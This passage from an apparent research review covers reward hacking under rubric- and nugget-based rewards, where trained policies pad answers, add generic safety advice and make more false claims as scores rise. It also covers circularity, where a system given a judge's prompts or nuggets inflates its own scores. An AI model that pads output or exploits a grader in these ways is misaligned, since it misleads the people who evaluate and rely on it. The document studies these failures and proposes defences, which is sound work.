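To look for an explanation in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require an answer to avoid errors or other faults accounted for 8.6%. The table shows how often the answers met each kind of criterion before and after training with the strong judge.

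| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning topics or stating facts | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Giving safety advice, such as seeing a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Making no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding particular content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was in safety advice, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, whatever the question. The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be false, repetitive or irrelevant.

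To see how this relates to errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Comparing across questions would have been misleading because hard questions lead to both fewer met criteria and more errors. As the answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, they also grew longer (r = 0.53), made more claims (r = 0.44) and made more false claims (r = 0.20). The share of claims that were false did not correlate with the number of these criteria met, so the longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. These correlations are consistent with the policy adding material to meet criteria, but they don't prove that the rubrics caused the decline.

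*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the incentive more directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changes. Naming another relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. Adding a needless, risky test did not lower it. A policy could therefore omit the most important advice and still increase its reward by naming one extra relevant item.

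This suggests that combining the criteria in a weighted sum also contributes to the decline. Length alone does not explain it, because a run with half the response limit produced answers 42% shorter that scored almost the same on the physicians' criteria (27.1 compared with 26.0).

### Why nugget rewards are probably more exposed

Every criterion in a nugget list checks whether the answer contains something, and nugget recall is a weighted sum of those criteria. If rubrics with 90% of their weight on presence lead a policy to pad its answers, rewarding nugget recall alone should cause at least as much padding. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used a pure nugget list as the reward. It fits the earlier result from *From Refuse to Richness*, where rewarding only coverage made Qwen's answers much longer and less grounded.

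The difference may be smaller for two reasons. A nugget list doesn't reward routine safety advice, which produced the largest gain in the medical rubrics. The few criteria in those rubrics about avoiding faults may also have done little to restrain the policy. Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics and got the same score, so raising the share of presence-based criteria from 90% to 100% might not change much.

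Rewards based only on recall have had similar effects on other tasks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to critique answers and rewarded it for recall of the points in human critiques. The model learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as its reward rose. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a model that answers chemistry questions with software tools for recall of the necessary tool calls. The model made 98% of those calls, but it averaged 18 calls per question when about three were needed. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97% of cases the model used up its allowance of calls without answering the question. Tool calls are very different from sentences in an answer, but the incentive to add more is similar.

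## Changing the list, the judge or the training to limit inflation

A developer can try to limit inflated scores by changing the list of criteria, the judge or the training procedure, which address different faults. A better judge gives less undeserved credit, but it can't penalise padding that no criterion covers. Improving the list helps little if the judge misapplies the criteria.

### Why faults are harder to list than facts

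Sources provide the facts for a nugget list, but they don't list the mistakes an answer might make. An answer about the triangle trade could name the wrong kingdom, give the wrong century or claim that African rulers owned the ships. A criterion against one of these errors won't catch the others, and the policy may start making new ones as training changes it.

A general criterion such as "every claim is correct" covers all errors but is a weak deterrent. On a list with 20 nuggets of the same weight, failing it lowers the score no more than missing one nugget does. Once an answer contains one false claim, further false claims don't lower the score any more.

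Ryu and colleagues tested this remedy on medical rubrics. They added two general criteria, that every part of an answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. With these additions, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the original in only 4.3% of comparisons, up from 3.1%. Giving more weight to the rubric's existing criteria about faults raised the share to 8.5%. In both cases the answers were still more than three times as long as the original model's.

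### A penalty for each unsupported claim

Subtracting a fixed amount for every unsupported claim makes the second error cost as much as the first. Suppose a question has ten nuggets of equal weight and the policy writes these two invented answers:

| | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 8 | 25 |
| Correct sentences with one nugget each | 6 | 8 |
| True sentences without a nugget | 2 | 12 |
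| Sentences with an unsupported claim | 0 | 5 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Recall alone puts the padded answer first. With a penalty of λ per unsupported claim, the reward is

reward = recall − λ × number of unsupported claims

The concise answer still scores 0.60, and the padded one scores 0.80 − 5λ. They tie at λ = 0.04, and the concise answer scores higher with any larger penalty. For example, the padded answer scores 0.70 at λ = 0.02 and 0.50 at λ = 0.06.

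A penalty just above 0.04 reverses the ranking of this pair but may still be too small for training. Each nugget is worth 0.10, so a sentence that adds both a nugget and a false claim still raises the reward unless λ is at least 0.10. If the penalty is very large, the policy can avoid it by saying little, as it did when grounding was the only reward.

The threshold also depends on how many unsupported claims the judge catches. If it misses two of the five, λ has to exceed 0.067 to reverse the ranking. A penalty on the share of unsupported claims would be easier to evade, because adding 25 more harmless sentences would halve the padded answer's share. Neither penalty affects the 12 true but unnecessary sentences.

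### Counting the sentences an answer needs

Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, also penalizes unneeded sentences. It defines precision as the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, then combines this with recall in an F-measure like the one TREC used in 2003. If only sentences with nuggets count as necessary, the concise answer above has a precision of 6/8 and the padded one 8/25. With precision and recall weighted equally, the concise answer scores 0.67 and the padded one 0.46.

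To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge matches them to the criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, which the program divides equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences address a criterion about firearms, each gets a quarter of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total across all criteria reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer.

The table shows Ryu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. The preference column shows how often GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

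| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to original | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric recall | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Recall, with new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, equal weights | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

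FORK kept most of the gain in recall while making answers much shorter and more precise. Rewarding overall preference produced answers that won almost as many comparisons but had lower recall. When the reward was instead a simple average of precision and recall, recall fell to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content.

The instructions given to GPT-5.4 favoured short, accurate answers, which is close to what FORK rewards. With different instructions, it chose the FORK model's answers even more often, in 84.8% of comparisons, but no people judged the answers. When used with a nugget list, FORK treats a correct, useful fact that isn't on the list as unnecessary, so an incomplete list would teach the policy to leave such facts out.

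### Criteria that count only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine into a score. Its method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups, and a group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. An answer can no longer earn easy points from a group while missing the most important advice.

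With ordinary scoring, training had lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' separate criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. With ProRubric the score fell only to 36.8, and coverage of the question-specific criteria was slightly higher than with ordinary scoring. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave 34.9. Having the judge grade the whole checklist at once, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, gave 36.7, so a developer may not need the groups. Changing the criteria's weights did not help (25.3).

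All of these scores are still far below the untrained model's. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because adding material can still complete another group of criteria. Large groups also produce more ties. With all the criteria in one group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers, and group-relative training can't learn from those sets.

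### Repairing a list before training

Developers can look for a list's weaknesses before the policy learns to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have one language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model confirms that the fault is real and serious, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric adds a check that catches the error.

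Across nine sets of paired answers, accuracy at picking the better answer was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics and 70.1% with rubrics written in one step. Accuracy with repaired rubrics dropped to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on 2,000 chatbot requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with one-step rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones. This gain is useful, but it doesn't show whether false claims increased during training. The method also takes many model calls per question, and a mistake by the model that confirms faults can add a bad criterion.

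The attacking model can miss weaknesses. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubric generators on tasks that have no valid answer and come with a record of which claims the evidence permits. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, adversarial answers exploited at least 36% of every generator's rubrics, but none of the rubrics that followed the record. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers verify an exploit. Three verification set-ups gave exploit rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same rubrics, answers and scores.

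### Rewriting the list during training

The list can also change as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares the current policy's answers with an earlier version's at every training step. A language model examines eight pairs of answers per question and turns the differences into about eight new criteria.

One of their examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the answer mention limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which the question didn't require. Both get full marks under the fixed rubric, but comparing the two answers can reveal the difference.

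The new criteria raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, and a fixed set of general requirements reached 30.3%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from longer answers. When Ryu and colleagues tested the method (the third row of their table above), the answers were also almost as long as with the ordinary reward.

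In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a model that searches the web and writes reports. They write the initial criteria from search results and keep them throughout training. At each step, a language model adds positive criteria for useful facts that the policy has newly found and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. The new positive criteria also help with pool bias, because the policy can get credit for facts that the first search missed. Training without the new criteria lowered the average benchmark score by up to two points, but the benchmarks were mostly rubric-based, so this is weak evidence about padding.

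To limit computation, Shao and colleagues keep only the added criteria on which the current answers differ most. If every answer has the same fault, they all score the same on the criterion against it, so the program removes that criterion. Comparing the policy's answers only with each other therefore can't correct a fault they all share. One advantage of Rezaei and colleagues' approach is that it compares them with the original model's answers, which could correct such a fault.

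Shan and Shao warn that when the criteria and the policy change together, the criteria can drift and errors can feed back into training. A developer who changes the list also needs a fixed list for evaluation, since a rising score may mean only that the new list is easier.

### Changing the judge

Using a stronger model is the only change to the judge that these studies tested directly as a training reward. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it greatly reduced false credit but did not stop the answers from getting worse. When they screened possible judges, they also found that a strong judge does not have to be large. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference panel on 90% of medical criteria, compared with 92% for a model six times its size. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% and gave false credit in 37% of its verdicts.

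Splitting compound facts should help prevent the one-third of false credits that came from accepting part of a criterion. Yang and colleagues require each criterion to make a single demand, but they don't measure that rule's effect. But splitting also lets a policy earn half the credit by including only the easier half of a fact. A developer could avoid this by having the judge check the halves separately and giving credit only if both are present.

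Another proposal is to make the judge quote the passage in the answer that contains each nugget. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the answer, which should reduce credit for things the judge only inferred. This would help less when the judge quotes a real passage that is on the right topic but doesn't state the nugget.

*MetaRubric* (2026) tests for both problems by deleting the passage that supposedly earned the credit and judging the answer again. Sometimes the credit remains, often for empty assurances or generic safety advice. Removing one such credit can turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative, so training discourages the answer instead of reinforcing it.

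Several judges could also vote on each nugget. But the two training judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared made the same kinds of mistakes, so a vote may leave many of them uncorrected. Similarly, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which combining several learned reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

### Hiding part of the list

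*Rubric Dropout* scores each answer on a random part of the list, without changing the list or the judge. If half of 20 nuggets are hidden, ten count towards the reward at one step and a new random ten count the next time the question comes up. A trick that satisfies one nugget then raises the reward only some of the time. The method scores all answers in a group on the same ten, since otherwise one answer could get a higher reward just because its nuggets were easier.

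The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to separate test questions, using criteria that were not part of training. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so it was too expensive to grade every training answer.

With the ordinary reward, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The table gives Claude's scores, and the late average covers steps 400 to 600.

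| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout, which hides some of the criteria, slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with half the criteria hidden, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. In medicine, hiding 60% gave a worse result than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the list remained. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most gave an even worse result, at 27.0%.

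The gain in medicine could be chance, since nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria hidden, which had two runs. Their late averages were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary reward. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one copy often stays when the other is hidden. If each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout hides similar criteria together and scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two runs just mentioned. The earlier block run scored 1.1 points lower than the stronger run.

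Claude also graded with a rubric, so its scores don't cover errors and padding outside the criteria. Dropout should help less with those, because every nugget still counts at some steps and no step penalises useless text.

### Stopping early and limiting length

In these runs, stopping training at its peak would have helped more than dropout. Training with the ordinary reward peaked at 67.5% in science, ten points above the late average when half the criteria were hidden. But a developer can find the peak only with a signal that the policy isn't trained on, such as a stronger judge's score on separate questions. The self-internalization gap takes fewer resources to measure, but it can't reveal a bad list.

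The checks have to start early. In a repeat of the medical training for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the ordinary reward lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. With ProRubric, the score was still 50.3 at that point but fell to 35.3 by the end of training.

Halving the length limit barely improved the score on those criteria. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored the score, but only because it nearly stopped the policy from learning.

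### An order of checks before training

No study has tested these remedies together on a nugget list. The order below puts the checks that need the fewest resources first and leaves changes to training until the list and the judge are sound.

1. Compare a sample of lists with their sources. Correct false or outdated nuggets, split compound ones and merge duplicates.
2. Edit some of the untrained policy's answers and recompute the reward. Remove a vital fact, add a false claim, and add ten useless sentences. If the reward doesn't fall each time, change the formula before training.
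3. Have people label several of the policy's answers to each question, and compare the judge's labels and rankings with theirs. Look especially for false credit, and delete credited passages to see whether the credit disappears.
4. Set the penalty for unsupported claims using pairs of concise and padded answers that people have ranked. Check that a nugget can't pay for a false claim and that very short answers don't win.
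5. Choose measures that the policy won't be trained on. These should include a count of unsupported claims, answer length, and comparisons with the original model by people or a different judge who can't see the list.
6. Run a short pilot and check these measures every 10 or 20 steps from the start. If they get worse while the reward rises, stop and find out whether the judge or the list is responsible.
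7. Try dropout or new criteria during training only if the decline continues, and run each setting more than once.

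## Measuring progress when the system knows how it is graded

A system's design can make it fit its test too closely, even without training on a nugget score. Developers of RAG systems now use nuggets to write answers as well as to grade them. *From Nuggets to Clusters* (Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi, 2026) describes a system for the TREC 2025 RAG track in which GPT-4o extracts short facts from 20 passages per request and then writes a cited answer from them.

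This is a sensible way to write a complete answer, but it closely resembles how AutoNuggetizer makes the list used to grade the answer. The system and the test may use the same model, similar prompts and many of the same passages. The resulting inflation of scores is called circularity, and it can occur even if nobody means to cheat. Dietz gives an extreme example in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* using BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If an evaluator defined BM25's top 20 documents as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score without being a perfect search method.

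### Giving one system the test's nuggets and prompts

*Insider Knowledge* measures circularity with a system called Crucible, which *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. As in DoGMaTiQ, a language model (here Llama 3.3 70B) writes question nuggets from the retrieved documents and a classifier picks the best 20. For each question, Llama looks for passages that support an answer and condenses each passage into one sentence. Crucible keeps the sentence that Llama rates with the highest confidence, cites its source, and joins the chosen sentences into a report.

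The test used the 19 report requests from NeuCLIR 2024, with a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Human assessors had read the relevant documents in the original languages and written all the nuggets, 10 to 20 per request. Auto-ARGUE, which also ran on Llama 3.3 70B, then produced all the scores by matching the reports to these nuggets and checking the citations.

The researchers gave Crucible information that a developer should not have. In some versions, it ran Auto-ARGUE's checks on its draft and dropped the sentences that failed. In others, it wrote from the assessors' nuggets instead of its own. The percentages below are relative changes, and the ranges cover reports of different lengths.

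| What Crucible had | Effect on Auto-ARGUE's scores |
|---|---|
| The judge's citation prompt | Citation support rose by 18% to 20% |
| The judge's nugget-matching prompt | Nugget density rose by 11% to 140%, but recall usually fell |
| The assessors' nuggets | Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59% |
| The assessors' nuggets and the judge's prompts | Recall, density, citation support and the share of relevant sentences reached 0.97 to 0.99 |

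When the system had both the nuggets and the prompts, the final grading mostly repeated checks that every sentence had already passed, so scores close to 1 are unsurprising.

The two leaks distort the score in different ways. A system that has the nuggets may really cover more of the listed facts, and by reading sentences, the researchers confirmed that Crucible did. But such a system's recall no longer measures whether it can find the important facts without being given them, as it would have to for any new request. A system that has the judge's prompts can raise its score without covering or supporting anything more, because it also keeps sentences that the judge wrongly accepts.

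Even a system that hasn't seen the nuggets can guess some of them. For a request about lawsuits against Bayer over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible came up with one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. It also wrote a sentence about how many cases Bayer had lost, which happened to answer the assessors' question about what the lawsuits alleged. The researchers expect more overlap when a model drafts the test's nuggets and people only edit them, as with most of the lists that NIST's assessors worked on for the 2024 RAG track.

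Even the ordinary version of Crucible may have had indirect access to information about the test. Dietz, Li and colleagues report in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* that they trained the question classifier for their TREC entries on NeuCLIR's human-written nuggets. If the NeuCLIR experiment used the same classifier, the ordinary version's recall was already inflated, and the gain of 44% to 59% understates the effect of having the list.

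To see whether people would notice an improvement, the six researchers compared two reports on the Roundup request, one from the ordinary version and one from a version with both the nuggets and the prompts. The researchers could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. The ordinary report had a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements. The other named the parties more clearly, and one researcher found its citations more trustworthy. The comparison can't establish that quality stayed the same, because it covered only one request and the judges had built the system, but a near-perfect score should have come with a more obvious improvement.

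### Automatic and human citation scores at TREC 2025

Early results from TREC 2025 allow a comparison with human ratings. In the RAGTIME track, where Auto-ARGUE scored the citations, *Insider Knowledge* reports that filtering sentences with Auto-ARGUE's own prompt raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. In the RAG track, where people rated the citations, scores for different versions of Crucible ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

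The team's TREC paper reports somewhat lower automatic scores but shows what each version did. The nugget check listed in the table removes sentences that do not match Crucible's own nuggets.

| Version of Crucible | RAGTIME, scored by Auto-ARGUE | RAG track, rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0.778 | not rated |
| Citation check | 0.922 | 0.585 |
| Citation and nugget checks | 0.912 | 0.686 |
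| Both checks, with the expected answer hidden during extraction | 0.921 | 0.798 |

Auto-ARGUE scored the three filtered versions almost the same, while people scored the best 0.21 higher than the worst. This may be because the filter had removed nearly every fault that Auto-ARGUE could detect, leaving those it could not. Dietz and colleagues consider this a possible weakness in the judge.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the tracks had different requests, documents and scoring rules. Human assessors also didn't rate any unfiltered Crucible answers, so the results don't show how much the filter improved citations by human standards.

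People and a model rated the same answers from the two runs by Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi. People gave them citation scores of 0.778 and 0.748, and GPT-OSS-120B gave them slightly higher scores of 0.822 and 0.792, in the same order. These answers were also written from nuggets, but the system did not filter them with the judge's prompt. Two runs are limited evidence, but they suggest that writing from nuggets doesn't by itself make automatic scores diverge from human ones.

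### When the system and the nugget list share a model

Ten of the 59 RAGTIME runs came from Crucible, which used Llama. When Li and colleagues had Llama write DoGMaTiQ's nuggets as well, these ten runs got highly inflated scores, even though nobody had leaked a nugget list or a prompt. The runs also formed a separate cluster on a plot comparing scores from automatic and human nugget lists. No such cluster appeared when Claude wrote the nuggets, but Li and colleagues expect that Claude's nuggets would also inflate the scores of a Crucible system running on Claude.

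They consider this circularity the main reason that Llama's list had a τ of only 0.319 with the ranking from human nuggets, compared with 0.734 for Claude's. Two of their other results suggest that it is only part of the reason. Keeping only each team's preferred run removed at least nine of the ten Crucible runs, since they all came from one team, but τ for Llama's list rose only to 0.485, still far below the 0.748 for Claude's. When human assessors also did the matching for the reference ranking, the two lists tied at 0.505, and Claude's did better only on the version of τ that gives more weight to the top systems (0.383 compared with 0.287). The shared model clearly inflated particular systems' scores, but its effect on the overall ranking is less certain.

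A judge can also look more accurate than it is when the reference scores come from the same model family. RAGTIME's reference scores came largely from Auto-ARGUE running on Llama. In tests by Farzi and colleagues, a Llama judge agreed with RAGTIME's combined score for coverage and citations more closely than a Qwen judge did (τ of 0.539 versus 0.473). On the RAG track, where the reference did not depend on Llama, Qwen was slightly ahead. Farzi and colleagues suggest that the shared model family explains the difference.

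### If every system used the same judge

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated search systems that use UMBRELA, the program that grades passages for AutoNuggetizer. In each ranking that systems had submitted to the 2024 RAG track, they moved the passages with UMBRELA's highest grades to the top. They then scored the new rankings with UMBRELA's grades and, separately, with human grades for 27 questions.

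The table gives Kendall's τ between the two sets of scores. Human grades determined which systems counted as the top ones.

| Systems compared | Original rankings | After re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

*Insider Knowledge* gives the drop as 0.89 to 0.63, but the first figure covers all 75 systems and the second only 60. For the same number of systems, τ fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, so the share of system pairs ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. The negative value for the top five means seven of their ten pairs were in the wrong order, though with so few systems this could easily be due to chance.

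UMBRELA's grades also produced much higher scores than human grades did. Twelve systems had an NDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the ranking.

Some of the drop in τ may have a harmless cause. Re-ranking every system with the same grades makes their results more alike, and similar systems are harder for any judge to rank. That would not explain why the scores themselves were so inflated.

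The problem can arise even when not every system uses the judge. For example, a team that included Clarke submitted a run designed to do well with an automatic judge, and it ranked 5th with UMBRELA's grades but 28th with human ones.

These experiments concern passage ranking, not nuggets, but the circularity arises for a similar reason. A judge that looks for nuggets does the same job as a system that checks its own draft, just as a judge that grades passages does the same job as a system that ranks them. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, consider a future in which evaluation and retrieval "collapse into each other entirely".

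### Better systems that are harder to measure

Developers can reply to these warnings, with good reason, that ideas from evaluation can make a system better. In the simulation by Clarke and Dietz, re-ranking with UMBRELA also consistently improved results under human grading. In a separate submission, re-ranking the track's baseline run with a language model moved it from 9th to 4th place under human assessment. Banning judges inside systems would therefore rule out a useful technique.

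The Crucible results support the same reply, though less directly. The table gives Auto-ARGUE's scores on the NeuCLIR requests.

| System | Nugget recall | Citation support |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible without the judge's prompts | 0.584 | 0.595 |
| Crucible with the judge's prompts | 0.562 | 0.932 |
| BulletPoints, the best NeuCLIR 2024 entry | 0.508 | 0.835 |
| GINGER, another nugget-based system | 0.230 | 0.450 |
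| GPT Researcher, a general research tool | 0.177 | 0.571 |

Crucible had the highest recall even without the judge's prompts or the assessors' nuggets. But Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that they developed it in close contact with NeuCLIR's organisers and Auto-ARGUE's developers. GINGER was designed for the RAG track and its different evaluation method, so the gap between the two systems may partly reflect the evaluation each team was designing for.

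Results on new requests were more modest. In RAGTIME, Crucible's nugget coverage ranged from 0.27 to 0.35, around the median of 0.33 for all runs. In preliminary RAG track results, its runs covered 0.48 to 0.54 of the nuggets, below the median of 0.62. It did better in the DRAGUN track, where its reports scored about 0.16 to 0.17 for content that matched the assessors' rubric, compared with a median of 0.11, but they also contradicted the rubric more often than the median run did. These results show that a large lead on a familiar test may not carry over to others. They don't prove that Crucible's earlier lead was false, because competing systems may have improved since NeuCLIR.

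The citation filter probably has some real benefit too. Dietz and colleagues read the sentences and concluded that most of the unfiltered citations were not wrong. The filter favoured passages that stated their support clearly, which helps a reader who wants to check a claim. But the rise from 0.595 to 0.932 doesn't measure that benefit, because Auto-ARGUE supplied both the filter and the score.

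Dietz argues that the measurement problem spreads because building a judge into a system brings real gains. Researchers first find that a judge agrees with people on existing systems, few of which use such a judge. Developers then build similar judges into their systems. These new systems differ from the ones the judge was tested on, so the earlier agreement is weak evidence that it will rank them correctly, and it may place a worse system above a better one. This is a prediction about the field as a whole, and so far the evidence comes from simulations and a few submissions.

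### Safeguards for a final evaluation

**Hidden nuggets.** Organisers can keep the nuggets and the judge's prompts secret until every team has submitted its answers. This prevents leaks, but the nuggets can still be guessed. They are harder to guess if people decide which facts matter before a model suggests any, as with the annotation tool that Dietz designed. Dietz writes that having a model propose the nuggets "significantly weakens the guardrail against circularity", but concedes that people find it increasingly hard to write nuggets that a model couldn't produce.

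Organisers could measure how predictable a hidden nugget list is by asking several models to write nuggets from the request alone and counting how many match the list. A matched nugget can still be vital, but including it in an answer is weak evidence that the system found it in the sources. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the list for errors. Publishing the list after the evaluation and writing a new one for the next round would solve most of this problem.

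The model that writes the nuggets or judges the answers should not come from the same family as the model in the system. This is easy to arrange for one system but not for a competition in which teams use many models. There, organisers could score every answer with judges from two families and look for systems whose rank depends heavily on the judge. Agreement between the judges is only partly reassuring because, as *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out, different families still share much of their training text.

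**Blind evaluation.** Developers can submit answers or software to a platform without seeing the material that will grade them. TREC Auto-Judge applies this to the judges. Its organisers anonymise the systems' answers, keep the human assessments secret and delay their release, so that companies can't train new models on them in the meantime. They also plan to use new topics each year. Farzi and colleagues note that some leakage is still possible, for instance if the topics come from search logs in a model's training data. A team that can submit many times could also tune its system to the returned scores, so organisers should limit attempts.

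**Human spot checks.** A random sample of answers may contain few from the systems that matter most. The sample should include the highest-scoring systems and any that use a judge internally, because their automatic scores were the least reliable. People should rate answers these systems wrote with and without the internal judge, not knowing which is which. Crucible's TREC results did not include this comparison. *Insider Knowledge* proposes adding Crucible's filters to other systems for the same purpose. If the filters raise the automatic scores but not the human ones, the judge has a weakness that developers could exploit, even by accident.

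Organisers need to repeat these checks in every round, since agreement on last year's systems may not hold for this year's.

Developers can track progress with a measure that played no part in development, such as expert ratings of completeness, human checks of citations, or a test of what readers have learned. They have to keep it out of the training reward and the system's internal checks, and they can't use it to choose between versions of the system. Otherwise they will select for that measure's errors too.

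Dietz argues that any automatic safeguard can eventually become part of a system. For example, a system could learn to satisfy several judges or many versions of a prompt. Human judgement is harder to build in, although reward models do learn from stored human ratings. For a final evaluation, people should therefore rate the answers after the system is finished.
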